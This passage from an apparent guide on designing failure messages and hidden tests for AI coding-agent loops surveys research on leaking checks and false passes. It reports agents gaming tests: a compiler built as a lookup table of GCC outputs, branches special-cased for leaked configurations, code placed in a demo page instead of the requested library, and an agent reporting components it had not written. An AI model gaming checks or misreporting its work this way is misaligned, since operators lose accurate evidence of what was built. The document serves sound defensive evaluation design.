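The published figure can improve only about 1/*η* times, so a short list of when it changed and to what describes the whole history. Blum and Hardt proved that, with *k* submissions, *n* hidden examples and a suitable step *η*, the published figure differs from the true error rate of the best submission by at most a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) with high probability. The guarantee holds however the entrants choose their submissions, but it does not cover submissions that fail to set a record.

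A ranking that publishes every score precisely can be wrong by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of hidden labels. This error grows much faster with *k* than the Ladder's does. Blum and Hardt showed this with an attack that submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them. The vote scores well on the hidden labels used for the ranking but no better than chance on any others. Real entrants' submissions seem to have caused little of this error. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from an actual competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary method of publishing precise scores.

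A simple version for a retry loop would round the share of tests passed down to the nearest tenth and report only the highest figure so far. Over ten attempts, this allows 92,378 possible programs, and about 280 tests are enough to restore the 4.6% bound, compared with 1,320 if the checker reports the exact number passed. Unlike a competition, though, a loop ends only when every test passes, so many attempts will score between 90% and 100%, and the agent would see the same figure for all of them.

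The protection also weakens if the checker keeps separate records for several criteria, such as correctness, speed and security, because each gives the agent another way to set a record. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the number of hidden examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. They then attacked four collections of language-model benchmarks. On average, the attacker's entry falsely took first place in 49% of trials when the attacker saw only new records in a single overall score, and in 95% when it saw the separate scores of every entry that no earlier one had beaten on every criterion.

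Those attacks used 2,048 submissions or more, so they are weak evidence about a single loop of ten attempts. They are more relevant to a suite that an operator uses for months, with agents that can read records of earlier loops. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that under the Ladder, the amount of hidden data needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls. Restarting a loop with notes from the last one is much like opening another account, so the operator should count the attempts from both loops together.

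### When the check itself contains the answer

These counts measure what the replies reveal about the tests, assuming the tests are sound. *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a check built around the answer. Zhu and Chang simulated a decision agent, not a language model, that responded to changing demand and stock levels. They planted faults in some of its components and used two diagnosis programs to find them. One searched exhaustively for the lowest-penalty explanation, and the other used a quick approximation.

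Zhu and Chang had expected the exhaustive search to win, but the two programs chose the same components in all 12 cases and each found the planted faults in 9 of the 12. An audit of nine cases explained the tie. Some of the check's rules referred only to the faulty component, which revealed the planted pair in all nine. After Zhu and Chang removed those rules, the pair was still revealed in eight of the nine, because each probe altered a single component and a rule then tested that same component. In all nine cases, the programs had nothing left to decide once they had drawn the obvious inferences.

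Nine cases in one simulator cannot show how common such leaks are, but this one survived its first repair, and others could too. An operator who deletes the expected value from a failure message may leave it in the test's name, a file path or a line of the traceback.

### Naming the requirement without the expected value

A safer message quotes the specification. The operator numbers the specification's requirements, assigns each test to one of them, and has the checker return the text of a requirement that the program violated. For the duration task, the message might read, "Requirement 4: when a duration contains several units, return their sum in seconds." The agent could already read that requirement in the specification, so the only new information is that its program violates it.

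The messages should come from a fixed list, written before the loop starts, with no values filled in from the failing test. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a system for auditing private files, uses such a list to limit what a questioner can extract. Its auditor may answer only True, False, Unsure or Error, so 40 questions yield at most 80 bits, even if the questioner tricks the auditor. If a model writes each failure message freely after reading the failed test, no comparable limit applies, and the model may copy the expected value into the message.

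Naming one violated requirement per rejection is better than listing them all. With ten requirements, naming one at a time takes about 470 tests under the worst-case bound, while naming any combination takes about 1,280. The checker can name the first violated requirement in the specification's order, so that the choice reveals nothing more.

The operator must also keep the test runner's own output away from the agent. pytest has options for shortening tracebacks and hiding local variables, but its closing summary can still include the failed comparison. It is simpler to write the full output to a file the agent cannot open and return only the chosen sentence. If a test enforces something the specification doesn't mention, the operator should add it to the specification so the agent can read it before the first attempt. The next section covers whether agents can repair their programs from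 so little information.

### Testing a message for leaks

Zhu and Chang recommend swapping the hidden target, mismatching the scope of the probe and the rule, and checking whether any real choice remains. An operator can adapt these ideas to failure messages:

1. Change the expected value in a failing test, say from 5400 to 5460, and run the same rejected program again. The message should be identical, character for character.
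2. Replace the input with another that tests the same requirement, such as "3h47m". The message should again stay the same.
3. Give a fresh model the specification and the message, and ask it to guess the failing input and the expected value. Give another fresh model only the specification and the name of the violated requirement. If the first guesses right more often, something in the message is leaking.

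The third check can find leaks that nobody thought to look for, but it takes many tests and repeated guesses to tell a leak from luck. It also shows which inputs are easy to guess. A model asked for a duration with mixed units may well produce "1h30m" unaided, in which case the operator should choose a less obvious input.

Running the loop with and without a detail gives the most direct evidence of whether that detail is a leak. Gallego did this after noticing that three task descriptions had accidentally disclosed the configuration reserved for the final check. The models had written special branches for that configuration in four cases, and all four disappeared when he removed only the disclosure. On one of those tasks, the speed of GPT-5.5's program on the reserved configuration fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times. The overall pass rate on the final check stayed about the same,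 so an operator who compared only pass rates would have missed the leak. Removing the disclosure does not help when a model can supply the value from general knowledge, as with the standard width of a cryptographic hash.

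## What agents lose when failure messages say less

Trimming a failure message makes sense only if agents can still repair their programs from what remains. The simplest way to test this is to give a model a faulty program and vary the message that comes with it. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with five models and 572 Python tasks from HumanEval (short, self-contained functions), CoderEval (functions from real projects) and SWE-bench. One message contained only a statement that the code was wrong and a request to fix it. Another contained the output of the failing tests, including inputs, expected values and error traces.

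*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with the same faulty programs and messages, and added a small version in Java.

### A bare rejection against full test output

The table gives the share of programs that each model repaired in one attempt.

| Tasks | Model | "The code is wrong" | Test output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, all Python tasks | Average of five | 53.1% | 57.9% |
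| Replication, HumanEval and CoderEval | GPT-4o | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| Replication, HumanEval and CoderEval | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% | 66.6% |
| Replication, CoderEval only | GPT-4o | 35.7% | 42.1% |
| Replication, HumanEval only | GPT-4o | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| Java extension, 50 logical errors | GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 82% |

The gaps are small and uneven. On CoderEval, test output helped GPT-4o repair about 15 more of the 230 programs. On HumanEval, GPT-4o repaired one fewer program with test output, although Dai and colleagues had found an advantage of about five points for the same model there. Averaged over the original study's five models, the gap was 6.3 points on HumanEval and 4.3 on CoderEval, which doesn't support the idea that detail matters more on harder code.

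The Java result has a simpler explanation. The tests asserted that conditions were true, and JUnit, the test runner, prints little when such an assertion fails, so the "test output" was not much more informative than a bare rejection. GPT-4o-mini had also planted the errors itself, which may have made them easy for it to repair.

In both studies, the tests that produced the failure messages also scored the repairs. A model could therefore pass by copying an expected value from the test output, while a model told only that its code was wrong had no value to copy. The 4.8-point gap in the original study may therefore include false passes as well as genuine repairs. If one point of the gap is false passes, withholding the test output loses 3.8 genuine repairs for each false pass it prevents. Under the break-even rule, withholding it is then worthwhile only if a false pass does more than 3.8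 times as much harm as a genuine repair does good. If half the gap is false passes, the threshold falls to 1. The published pass rates don't show how much of the gap is false passes.

The same doubt applies to the results over several rounds. On CoderEval, the average gap between scores with test output and scores with a bare rejection grew from 5.3 points after one round to 8.7 after three. Each extra round gave the models another chance to use the detail, whether to fix the code or to game the tests.

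The models are also old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and Anthropic deprecated that version of Claude during the replication, so the numbers are a poor guide to what a current agent would lose.

Even these models did not always do better with more text. Messages from pylint, a program that looks for errors and poor style without running the code, led to repairs in 49.2% of cases, fewer than the bare rejection did. Advice from a model that had not seen the correct program also led to fewer repairs than the bare rejection (48.8%). When the adviser could see the correct program, the rate rose to 62.9%, but such advice can come close to giving away the answer.

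### Pass/fail against a full diagnosis, scored separately

*SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used separate checks for feedback and scoring. Each model read a hardware design and wrote a plain-language specification of it. The same model then rebuilt the design from the specification alone, and a formal equivalence checker compared the result with the original. After a failure, one version of the loop reported only that the specification had failed, while another returned compiler errors or a counterexample, such as a moment when the original counter reads 10 and the rebuilt one reads 0. The model could revise its specification twice. For the final score, a stronger model rebuilt the design and ran it against a benchmark's own tests.

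Six models, each tested on two benchmarks, scored highest with the full diagnosis in 9 of the 12 combinations and with only pass/fail in 4, counting one tie in both totals. On the benchmark of simple designs, retrying with only pass/fail raised the average score by about 2.0 points over a single attempt, and the diagnosis added another 2.1. On the benchmark of larger designs, the pass/fail retry added 2.1 points, but the diagnosis added only 0.4 more. Individual scores often varied by one to four points between runs, so that 0.4-point gain could easily be zero.

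The model writing the specification could see the original design, so it could have worked out for itself what the counterexample showed, and one would expect the benefit to be modest. Chang and colleagues withheld the counterexamples from the model rebuilding the design, because these could reveal the original and let that model bypass the specification. They did give it its compiler errors, which concerned only the code it had just written. Operators can divide their own failure messages in much the same way.

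### Telling the agent what the checker would accept

Detail made a far larger difference in a set of text games. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) built VeriHarness, in which a model submits a plan of up to four commands and a program runs them in the game. The model had four tries at each of 50 games. The only useful information in the shortest message was the position of the invalid command. A longer message also repeated the rejected command, and the two longest added a list of up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point.

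| Message | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error only | 28% | 16% |
| Location and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, with valid alternatives, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, with valid alternatives, in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Almost all the improvement came from the list of alternatives. In one game, the model tried to open a chest that was already open and then `take spork`. The list included `take spork from type 4 chest`, which the model used in its next plan to win the game. Being told only that `open chest` had failed would not have given it that wording.

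That list contained the winning command, so it resembles a failure message that gives the expected value. Copying the command was harmless because winning the game was the whole task. A list of accepted values for a configuration setting is similarly safe to copy, unlike a list of the values a function should return for the test inputs.

Extra tries helped little without new information. In a subset of 15 games, neither model won more games with eight tries than with four when it received only the original error. This may be partly because the models were set to choose their most likely output each time. But when Ray and Goyal let Qwen's output vary, Qwen still won only 17 of 60 runs with the original error, compared with 44 with the alternatives in labelled fields.

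The hardware tasks in *Trace2Skill* (Du and Pinckney, 2026) show that an agent can benefit from information that the checker has and the agent lacks. Du and Pinckney took eight Verilog tasks that their agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had never passed. Hidden tests judged the final work. In some runs the agent could also consult those tests up to three times and learn how many had passed, at what stage the failure occurred and where to look next. With this feedback alone, the agent solved two of the eight tasks, each at least once in four runs.

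Du and Pinckney then let other models rewrite the agent's instructions based on earlier runs, with 80 runs per task. This solved three tasks with only a final pass or fail, and six when the detailed feedback was added. Three tasks went from no passes in 80 runs to 1, 11 and 35 passes.

The task with 35 passes was to design a small processor. The agent's design compiled and ran with the agent's own commands but failed in the checker's build until the agent corrected how it included shared header files and listed its source files. All 35 passing runs had used the feedback. On the task with 11 passes, a radio decoder, many failing agents had relied on their own tests, whose settings did not match the checker's. Nine of the 11 passing runs had consulted the checker about failures at a block length of 192. In both cases, the operator could have put much of the missing information in the specification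 without revealing any test results.

The hidden tests that scored the rescued tasks had also guided the work on them, through as many as 240 consultations per task and through instructions that carried lessons from one batch of runs to the next. Du and Pinckney say the experiment does not measure generalisation. An operator who wanted to know whether the processor worked under other conditions would need a separate set of tests not used in the loop.

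Detailed feedback also seems to do little to help agents with other tasks. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that keep notes from failed tasks for use on later ones. The checker's feedback improved the agents' understanding of their failures but produced only limited gains on unseen tasks, while records of successful runs helped considerably more. Agents that receive less detailed failure messages therefore probably lose little long-term learning.

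### Starting again without the failed program

The comparisons so far leave out the simplest alternative, which is to discard the failed attempt and give the model the original task again. The checker then reveals almost nothing, because the next attempt does not depend on any test content.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) compared starting over with repairing the failed program on 378 short Python tasks. After a failure, small Qwen coding models got up to eight more attempts. In one condition, they saw only the original task. In a second, they saw their failed program and a notice that it was wrong. In a third, they also saw the failing input, the expected value and the value their program had returned.

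| Model size | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

Showing models the test output did not measurably improve their results over telling them only that their program had failed, and the two smaller models did better with fresh attempts than with either kind of feedback. The failing inputs came from the same suite that scored the programs, which should have favoured the models that saw them. Verma attributes the result to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh.

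Whether repair with test output looks worthwhile depends on the comparison. The smallest model solved 56.6% of tasks on its first attempt. Repair raised that by 12.2 points, but fresh attempts would have raised it by 18.3.

Verma also found that showing the failed program did less harm when a model's first attempts were better. It lowered results by 13.8 points for a model that initially solved 20% of the tasks, and by 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. It may not hurt a current coding agent at all on tasks like these.

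İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a similar experiment on 290 harder cases, which a small model had already failed eight times, and scored the results partly on hidden tests. Showing only the failed code led to 8 solutions. Adding generic bullet points led to 11, while adding facts from running the code led to 26, so the facts themselves seem to have helped. But fresh attempts also led to 26. In a small separate sample, the generic bullet points did better than the facts, which makes the finding that facts helped less secure.

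These results fit the FeedbackEval experiments better than they may appear to. Dai and colleagues always showed the model the faulty program, so they measured whether test output helps a model that can see it. Test output can help in that case even if the model would have done better without seeing the program.

### What a proof checker isolates

When more detail in failure messages raises the pass rate on finite tests, some of the extra passes may come from special-casing. Hidden tests catch some of this, but they are finite too. A proof checker largely removes the problem. In Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, the model receives an exact theorem and must supply a proof, which the checker accepts only if every step follows. The theorem is in the prompt and covers all its cases, so error messages contain no hidden expected values to copy, and there is no sample of inputs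 to special-case. As long as the agent cannot change the theorem or leave steps unproved, every accepted proof solves the task as stated, and any rise in the acceptance rate measures the value of the added detail.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, used Lean in this way. They gave two models difficult competition problems, each with one of the model's own failed proofs and the error Lean had reported for it. They varied which parts the model saw and counted the problems it solved at least once in four tries.

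| What the prompt added to the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to prove it | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| These and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| These, the failed proof and its error | 40 | 12 |
| These, the failed proof and a similar error from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| These and the correct error, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
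| These and a similar error from another problem, without the proof | 47 | 32 |

Including the failed proof hurt Qwen's results, and adding the correct error message reversed most of the harm. An error message from another problem helped less, so the content of the message mattered. Without the failed proof, the correct message was no better than the wrong one, and neither had a clear advantage over asking again. DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from correct error messages, with or without the failed proof.

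Qwen's benefit came mostly from 50 problems on which its failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version that the checker rejects. On these, the correct error raised the number solved from 8 to 25, while a mismatched error raised it to 15. The correct error showed that the proof was written for the wrong version, and Qwen could write for the right one. DeepSeek-Prover's errors often flagged names that the mathematical library had since changed. The model may not have been able to supply the new names, in which case an error rejecting the old ones was of little use.

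Li and Li also ran longer loops of up to 64 attempts, on 11 problems per model with ten runs of each. Qwen solved 44.5% when it could see its failed proofs and their correct error messages (repair), and 62.8% with fresh attempts. With only 11 problems, this difference is suggestive, and its 95% interval runs from 42 points in favour of fresh attempts to 5 in favour of repair. Correct error messages still helped when Qwen could see its failed proofs, since it solved 22.7% with the proofs alone. With the error messages alone, it solved 63.6%, about the same as with fresh attempts. The difference was much clearer for DeepSeek-Prover, which solved 24.5% with repair and 75.3% with fresh attempts.

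Each repair attempt with Qwen also used about 9,100 input tokens (pieces of text), compared with 115 for a fresh attempt, because the repair prompt included the history of earlier attempts.

These experiments used raw histories of failed proofs, with Qwen's step-by-step reasoning switched off. Li and Li cite work by Requena and colleagues in which stronger models, with library search and better management of their notes, did better through repeated refinement than through single attempts. The Lean results are therefore stronger evidence against filling the prompt with old failures than against feedback in general.

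A proof checker's results can also mislead. Thirty of the problems in each set used notation that the installed library no longer accepts, so every attempt on them failed regardless of the prompt. An accepted proof establishes only the statement given to the checker, which may omit requirements. Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, removed requirements from the formal specifications of 16 small programs in Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust code. Claude Sonnet 5 then wrote 48 implementations. The checker accepted 42 of them against the weakened specifications, but only 14 after Agrawal restored the missing requirements.

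In his main experiment, Agrawal asked four models to find wrong programs, rather than correct ones, that the weakened specification would accept, to expose its gaps. The experiment used 12 of the programs. Models that received the checker's results and visible test results between attempts succeeded in 27.1% of cases. They succeeded in 49.3% when a message that nothing had been evaluated replaced those results in the same layout, and in 59.0% when they made independent attempts with no feedback. One likely reason is that the feedback drew models back towards correct programs, although the prompt still asked for wrong ones. Malformed code accounted for part of the 32-point gap between feedback and independent attempts, but 27 points remained after automatic syntax repairs.

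The effect did not appear in the comparable tests in Lean or Dafny, another verification language. It still suggests a simple precaution for operators who ask an agent to look for false passes that a test suite would allow. They can collect several independent attempts before running the checker on any of them.

### What the agent can find out for itself

An agent loses nothing when a checker withholds a detail that the agent can get by running its own code. Compiler errors are the clearest case. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) reports that access to a compiler cut syntax errors by 75% and undefined references by 87%, the two categories in which error messages clearly identified the line and the fault. An agent that can run a compiler will see these errors whatever the checker returns, and they reveal nothing about the tests.

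An agent can also write tests from the specification. Suppose its `to_seconds` function ignores everything after the first unit. If the specification allows durations to combine units, the agent can try "1h30m", see 3600 where it expected 5400, and fix the fault itself. But if the hidden tests require "1.5h" to raise an error and the specification doesn't cover decimals, the agent may test "1.5h", get 5400 and conclude that the function is correct.

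Real coding agents are often in that second position. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) compared agents with and without the ability to execute code on two sets of 100 SWE-bench tasks, and found no statistically significant difference in success for any combination of agent and task set. With so few tasks in each set, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. The failed cases are more informative. In 81% to 100% of them, the work had passed the agent's own checks before it failed the official ones. An agent that misreads a requirement will usually repeat the mistake in its tests.

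The information that only the checker can supply is therefore mostly evidence that the agent has misunderstood something. This evidence is more useful when the agent is less likely to find the right answer without it. If each fresh attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success, so a detailed message adds little. If each attempt has a 1% chance, ten attempts give less than a 10% chance. If success depends on an arbitrary name, a private rule or an undocumented build setting, the chance may be close to zero, and more attempts will mainly create more opportunities for a false pass.

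Detailed feedback can also help when the specification is complete but the search is hard. In *SWE-Test* (2026), agents look for an input that drives a program into a chosen branch of a target function. With feedback from the verifier, 75.2% of runs reached the function and 48.4% of those went on to succeed, compared with 62.6% and 30.8% without it. The overall success rate was therefore about 36% with feedback and 19% without. Any input that reaches the branch is a correct answer, however the agent found it, so an operator has no reason to withhold this kind of feedback.

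For ordinary coding tasks, there is much less reason to reveal test inputs and expected values once the operator has added to the specification every fact the agent couldn't guess, as recommended earlier. A concrete example can still help an agent find a subtle fault.

None of these experiments tested the message recommended earlier, which names only the violated requirement. Agents that receive it should succeed more often than those given a bare rejection and less often than those given full test output, but this is uncertain, because a condensed message can do worse than a shorter one. In *MoMHa* (2026), a model searched for better ways to set up an agent on a text-classification task. The best set-up reached 41.0% accuracy when the model saw only scores, 34.9% when it also saw a written summary of the failures, and 57.0% when it saw the full records. The suggested reason is that the summaries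 hid which of several steps had gone wrong. A requirement that covers a dozen behaviours could mislead an agent in the same way, so it is better to split it into narrower ones before the loop starts.

An operator can measure the loss by running the same tasks under four conditions: fresh attempts, a bare rejection, a message naming the failed requirement, and full test output. All four should be scored on tests that supplied none of the messages. The bare message should state that the attempt was rejected. The no-feedback prompt in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) omits this, showing the model its last program and describing it as uncertain to pass. Each condition should also have the same token budget, since a long failure history can use as many tokens as dozens of fresh attempts.

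## Keeping some tests hidden from the agent

Besides shortening failure messages, an operator can hide whole tests from the agent, including their inputs and expected values, and use them to judge work that has passed the visible tests. Hidden tests catch answers copied from the visible tests, as well as honest mistakes that the visible tests miss. They are fair only if the specification states every requirement they check, and they stop being useful if the agent can find them some other way.

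### How to divide the tests

1. Number the requirements in the specification and assign each test to the requirements it checks.
2. Leave the agent the project's existing tests, one plain test for each requirement, and the names of any functions, files or error types that the hidden tests will use.
3. Write hidden tests that combine requirements which the visible tests check one at a time.
4. Run the hidden tests on a known good solution. Then ask someone who has read only the specification whether each expected result follows from it.
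5. Decide before the loop starts when the hidden tests will run and what the agent will learn from them.

For the duration task, the division might look like this:

| Requirement | Visible test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Several units: return their sum | "1h30m" gives 5400 | "2h45m10s" gives 9910 |
| A leading minus makes the whole duration negative | "-2h" gives -7200 | "-1h30m" gives -5400 |
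| Spaces between units are allowed | "1h 30m" gives 5400 | "-1h 30m 5s" gives -5405 |

If an agent's function applies the minus sign only to the first unit, it passes all three visible tests but returns -1800 for "-1h30m". The specification already determines the correct result for that input, so it is fair to fail the function. Ten requirements make only 45 pairs, so an operator can usually write a hidden test for each pair that makes sense.

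Hidden tests are safest when run once, after the visible tests have passed and the loop has ended. The agent then learns nothing from them, and work that fails goes to a person. If the operator instead sends the agent back to try again, the hidden tests become part of the checker and start to reveal information to the agent. A reasonable compromise is to run them only on work that has passed every visible test, allow one or two rejections, and tell the agent only which requirements it violated.

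### SpecBench

SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues, applies this division to much larger programs. It has 30 tasks in C, Python and Go, with reference solutions ranging from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the JSON data format to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. On average, a task has 59 visible tests, which check one feature each, and 93 hidden tests, which combine features. In the database task, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. Each reference solution passes both sets, so none of the tests is impossible.

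Three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) worked on the tasks with various models. A search program repeatedly prompted the agent for new versions and selected which to develop further. Pass rates on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings, but pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones under all three search programs tested. The gap tended to be larger for weaker models.

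The lookup-table compiler described earlier, with its gap of 97 points, is the extreme case. To build the table, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs. Removing GCC from the environment would have been impractical because the agent was writing its compiler in C and needed a way to build it. The hidden tests immediately exposed the trick to the researchers, but the search used only visible scores, so it selected the lookup table over a genuine compiler.

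Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps on larger tasks. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. They also fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed. It rose by 27 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21) and describes the worst runs rather than typical ones.

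Part of that growth may come from the long tasks having fewer visible tests per line of code. The short tasks have 53 visible tests on average for about 5,100 lines of reference code, or one test per 96 lines. The long tasks have 54 for about 45,600 lines, or one per 844. An operator who adds visible tests as a program grows might see a smaller increase, but SpecBench did not vary test density separately from program size.

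### Longer searches and more visible tests

In SpecBench, agents generally did not close the gap when they had more time. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. The worst gaps persisted and often widened.

An earlier study by the same group, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, followed 100 steps of work on programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program alone, and the hidden score was the speed of a full training run that used it. The share of tasks that improved on the visible score exceeded the share that improved on the hidden score by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Some of this gap probably arose without any gaming of the visible score, because a faster component does not always make the whole system faster. But an operator who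 saw only the visible score would have greatly overestimated what the extra 90 steps achieved.

Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they gave the agent more visible tests, which combined features, and kept the hidden set the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They argue that combined tests help an agent that could have built the feature but had no sign that it was missing, and may do harm when the combination is hard to build.

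These results need some caution because the SQL task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine percentage points in any one run. Adding visible tests can also shrink the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates without improving the program. Suppose an agent passes 70% of the hidden tests both before and after the change, but its visible pass rate falls from 100% to 80% because the new tests are harder. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 10. An operator who tries this should compare the hidden pass rates directly.

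It is sensible to start by showing the agent a few tests that combine features and hiding the rest. The agent can learn from the visible tests that features have to work together, which it would not learn from single-feature tests.

### A compiler that accepted invalid programs

SpecBench also includes a test of Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line Rust program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. The agent developed the compiler against GCC's "torture tests", more than 900 C programs, and it passes all of them. Zhao and colleagues then ran it on their own C compiler task, which it had not been built for. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Agents working on the task under one of the search programs had a median gap of 55 points.

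The failures occurred because the compiler accepted programs that a C compiler should reject. It compiled a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, a variable declared twice in the same scope, and a `break` outside any loop. It handled valid programs well and passed more than 97% of those that combined features. The torture tests contain only valid programs, so they would not have shown the agent that its compiler lacked these checks.

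The 14.5-point gap probably understates the problem, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from the torture tests, which the compiler had been built to pass. If it passed all 150, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%. A test is hidden only if the agent has never worked against it, so an operator who builds a hidden set from a public collection should first check which tests the agent used during development.

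This kind of fault is the best reason to keep hidden tests. They may add little for catching plain cheating, since Gabor and colleagues found that they improved only minimally on a model acting as judge. But a reader checking the compiler's code for signs of deception would have found none, because the fault was a missing part of the specification. The simplest way to find it is to list each requirement and ask what should happen when the input breaks it.

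### What hiding tests costs

Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench brought false passes close to zero but also lowered the pass rate on ordinary tasks. The drop in false passes was almost inevitable, because an agent is unlikely to return a wrong value it has never seen. It shows that hiding tests blocks this way of passing, not that the agents became more honest.

Zhong and colleagues show the loss on ordinary tasks in a chart but do not give its size in the text. Two other experiments give a rough idea of how large such losses are.

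*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on a series of change requests to the same project. Tests from earlier requests were left in the repository for the agent to read in one run but not in another, and tests for new behaviour were hidden in both. Seeing the old tests raised scores by four to five points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The old tests showed agents when they had broken existing behaviour and revealed names and conventions that the next request's tests would rely on.

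Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, did the reverse with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They showed it the official tests that normally stay hidden and let it revise its repairs to pass them. It then resolved 243 of 449 bugs, up from 229, a gain of about three percentage points. Since the same tests scored the repairs, some of that gain may be false passes. Of the 223 repairs that passed the revealed tests, 13 broke something else in the project.

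Losses of three to five points are small but not negligible. Suppose hiding tests loses 4.5 genuine solutions per 100 tasks and prevents 2.7 false passes, the number estimated earlier for a project in which 5% of tasks have contradictory tests. Hiding tests then breaks even if a false pass does about 1.7 times as much harm as a lost solution (4.5/2.7). If only 1% of tasks have contradictory tests, that ratio rises to about 8. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different experiments and leaves out false passes on solvable tasks, which hidden tests also catch.

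An operator can avoid much of what is lost by hiding new tests if the project's existing tests stay visible and the specification states the names and conventions. Neither of the two benefits that *BOBA* identifies depends on showing the agent the new tests.

### Hiding the content but returning the results

A hidden test can still influence the agent through its results. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied this with a suite of 222 browser tests. The agents had to take an interactive data table written for the web framework React and rebuild it for another framework, Angular, as a reusable library of components that other programmers could put into their own pages. In six runs, the agents had no access to the suite. In the other 12, they could run it whenever they liked and see each test's name and whether it had passed, but never its code.

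Without the suite, the agents produced genuine libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With it, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. The remaining agent never ran the suite and passed 161.

However, in 7 of those 11 runs, at least part of the requested library was missing or unused. The tests operated a demonstration page that the agents also wrote, and in these runs the agents had put the working code for features such as sorting and selection directly into that page. One agent that reported a finished set of components had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. Ma and colleagues confirmed the pattern by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run, disabling the library's column-resizing code had no effect on the 29 resizing tests. In another run, where the page did use the library, disabling that code made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

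Ma and colleagues do not regard this as cheating in the usual sense, since the page behaved as required. But the user had asked for something to reuse. The test results helped with Claude Opus 4.7 but hurt with GPT-5.5. With Opus 4.7, four of six runs with the suite produced a library that passed every test and was in use, while none of the runs without it did. With GPT-5.5, all five runs that used the suite left part of the library missing or unused.

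Part of the problem was what the tests exercised. If the operator writes the demonstration page and the page imports the agent's library, code outside the library can't pass. Ma and colleagues built such pages to score the six runs without the suite. More generally, hidden tests should use the work as its eventual user will.

Ahmed and colleagues tested an even smaller reply from the checker. A model generated a test from each bug report, and a second stage revised any repair that failed it, for up to 15 rounds. The model could also change the test, but it usually changed the code. The researchers then ran the official tests on the repairs that had newly passed.

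| What the model saw while revising | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: newly passing, of which wrong | GPT-4o: newly passing, of which wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The generated test and details of the failure | 22, of which 14 | 22, of which 13 |
| Details of the failure, without the test | 18, of which 13 | 17, of which 12 |
| Pass or fail only | 14, of which 8 | 16, of which 11 |

The numbers are too small to rank the three messages, but in every row more than half of the newly passing repairs were wrong. Among repairs that had passed the generated test without revision, 22% of Claude's and 33% of GPT-4o's were wrong. This fits the pattern described earlier, in which work accepted after several rejections deserves less trust.

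Reducing the message to one bit did not solve the problem because the generated tests were poor evidence of whether a repair was correct. In one example, the bug report was about the web framework Django displaying a certain kind of data in the wrong format. The generated test used only one valid value, but the official test also included a value that could not be converted, and the revised repair failed the official test. Hiding narrow tests won't make them much better at distinguishing correct repairs from incorrect ones.

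### How a hidden set wears out

A hidden test set loses value whenever its results influence later work. Failure messages are the most obvious way this happens, but an operator who reads the failed tests and adds a hint to the agent's instructions also passes on their content. An agent that leaves notes for the next loop may do the same. Choosing among finished versions by their hidden scores has a similar effect, even if no agent learns the scores. SpecBench's search would have kept the genuine compiler if it had used the hidden tests, but a long enough search would eventually have found versions that passed those tests and failed elsewhere.

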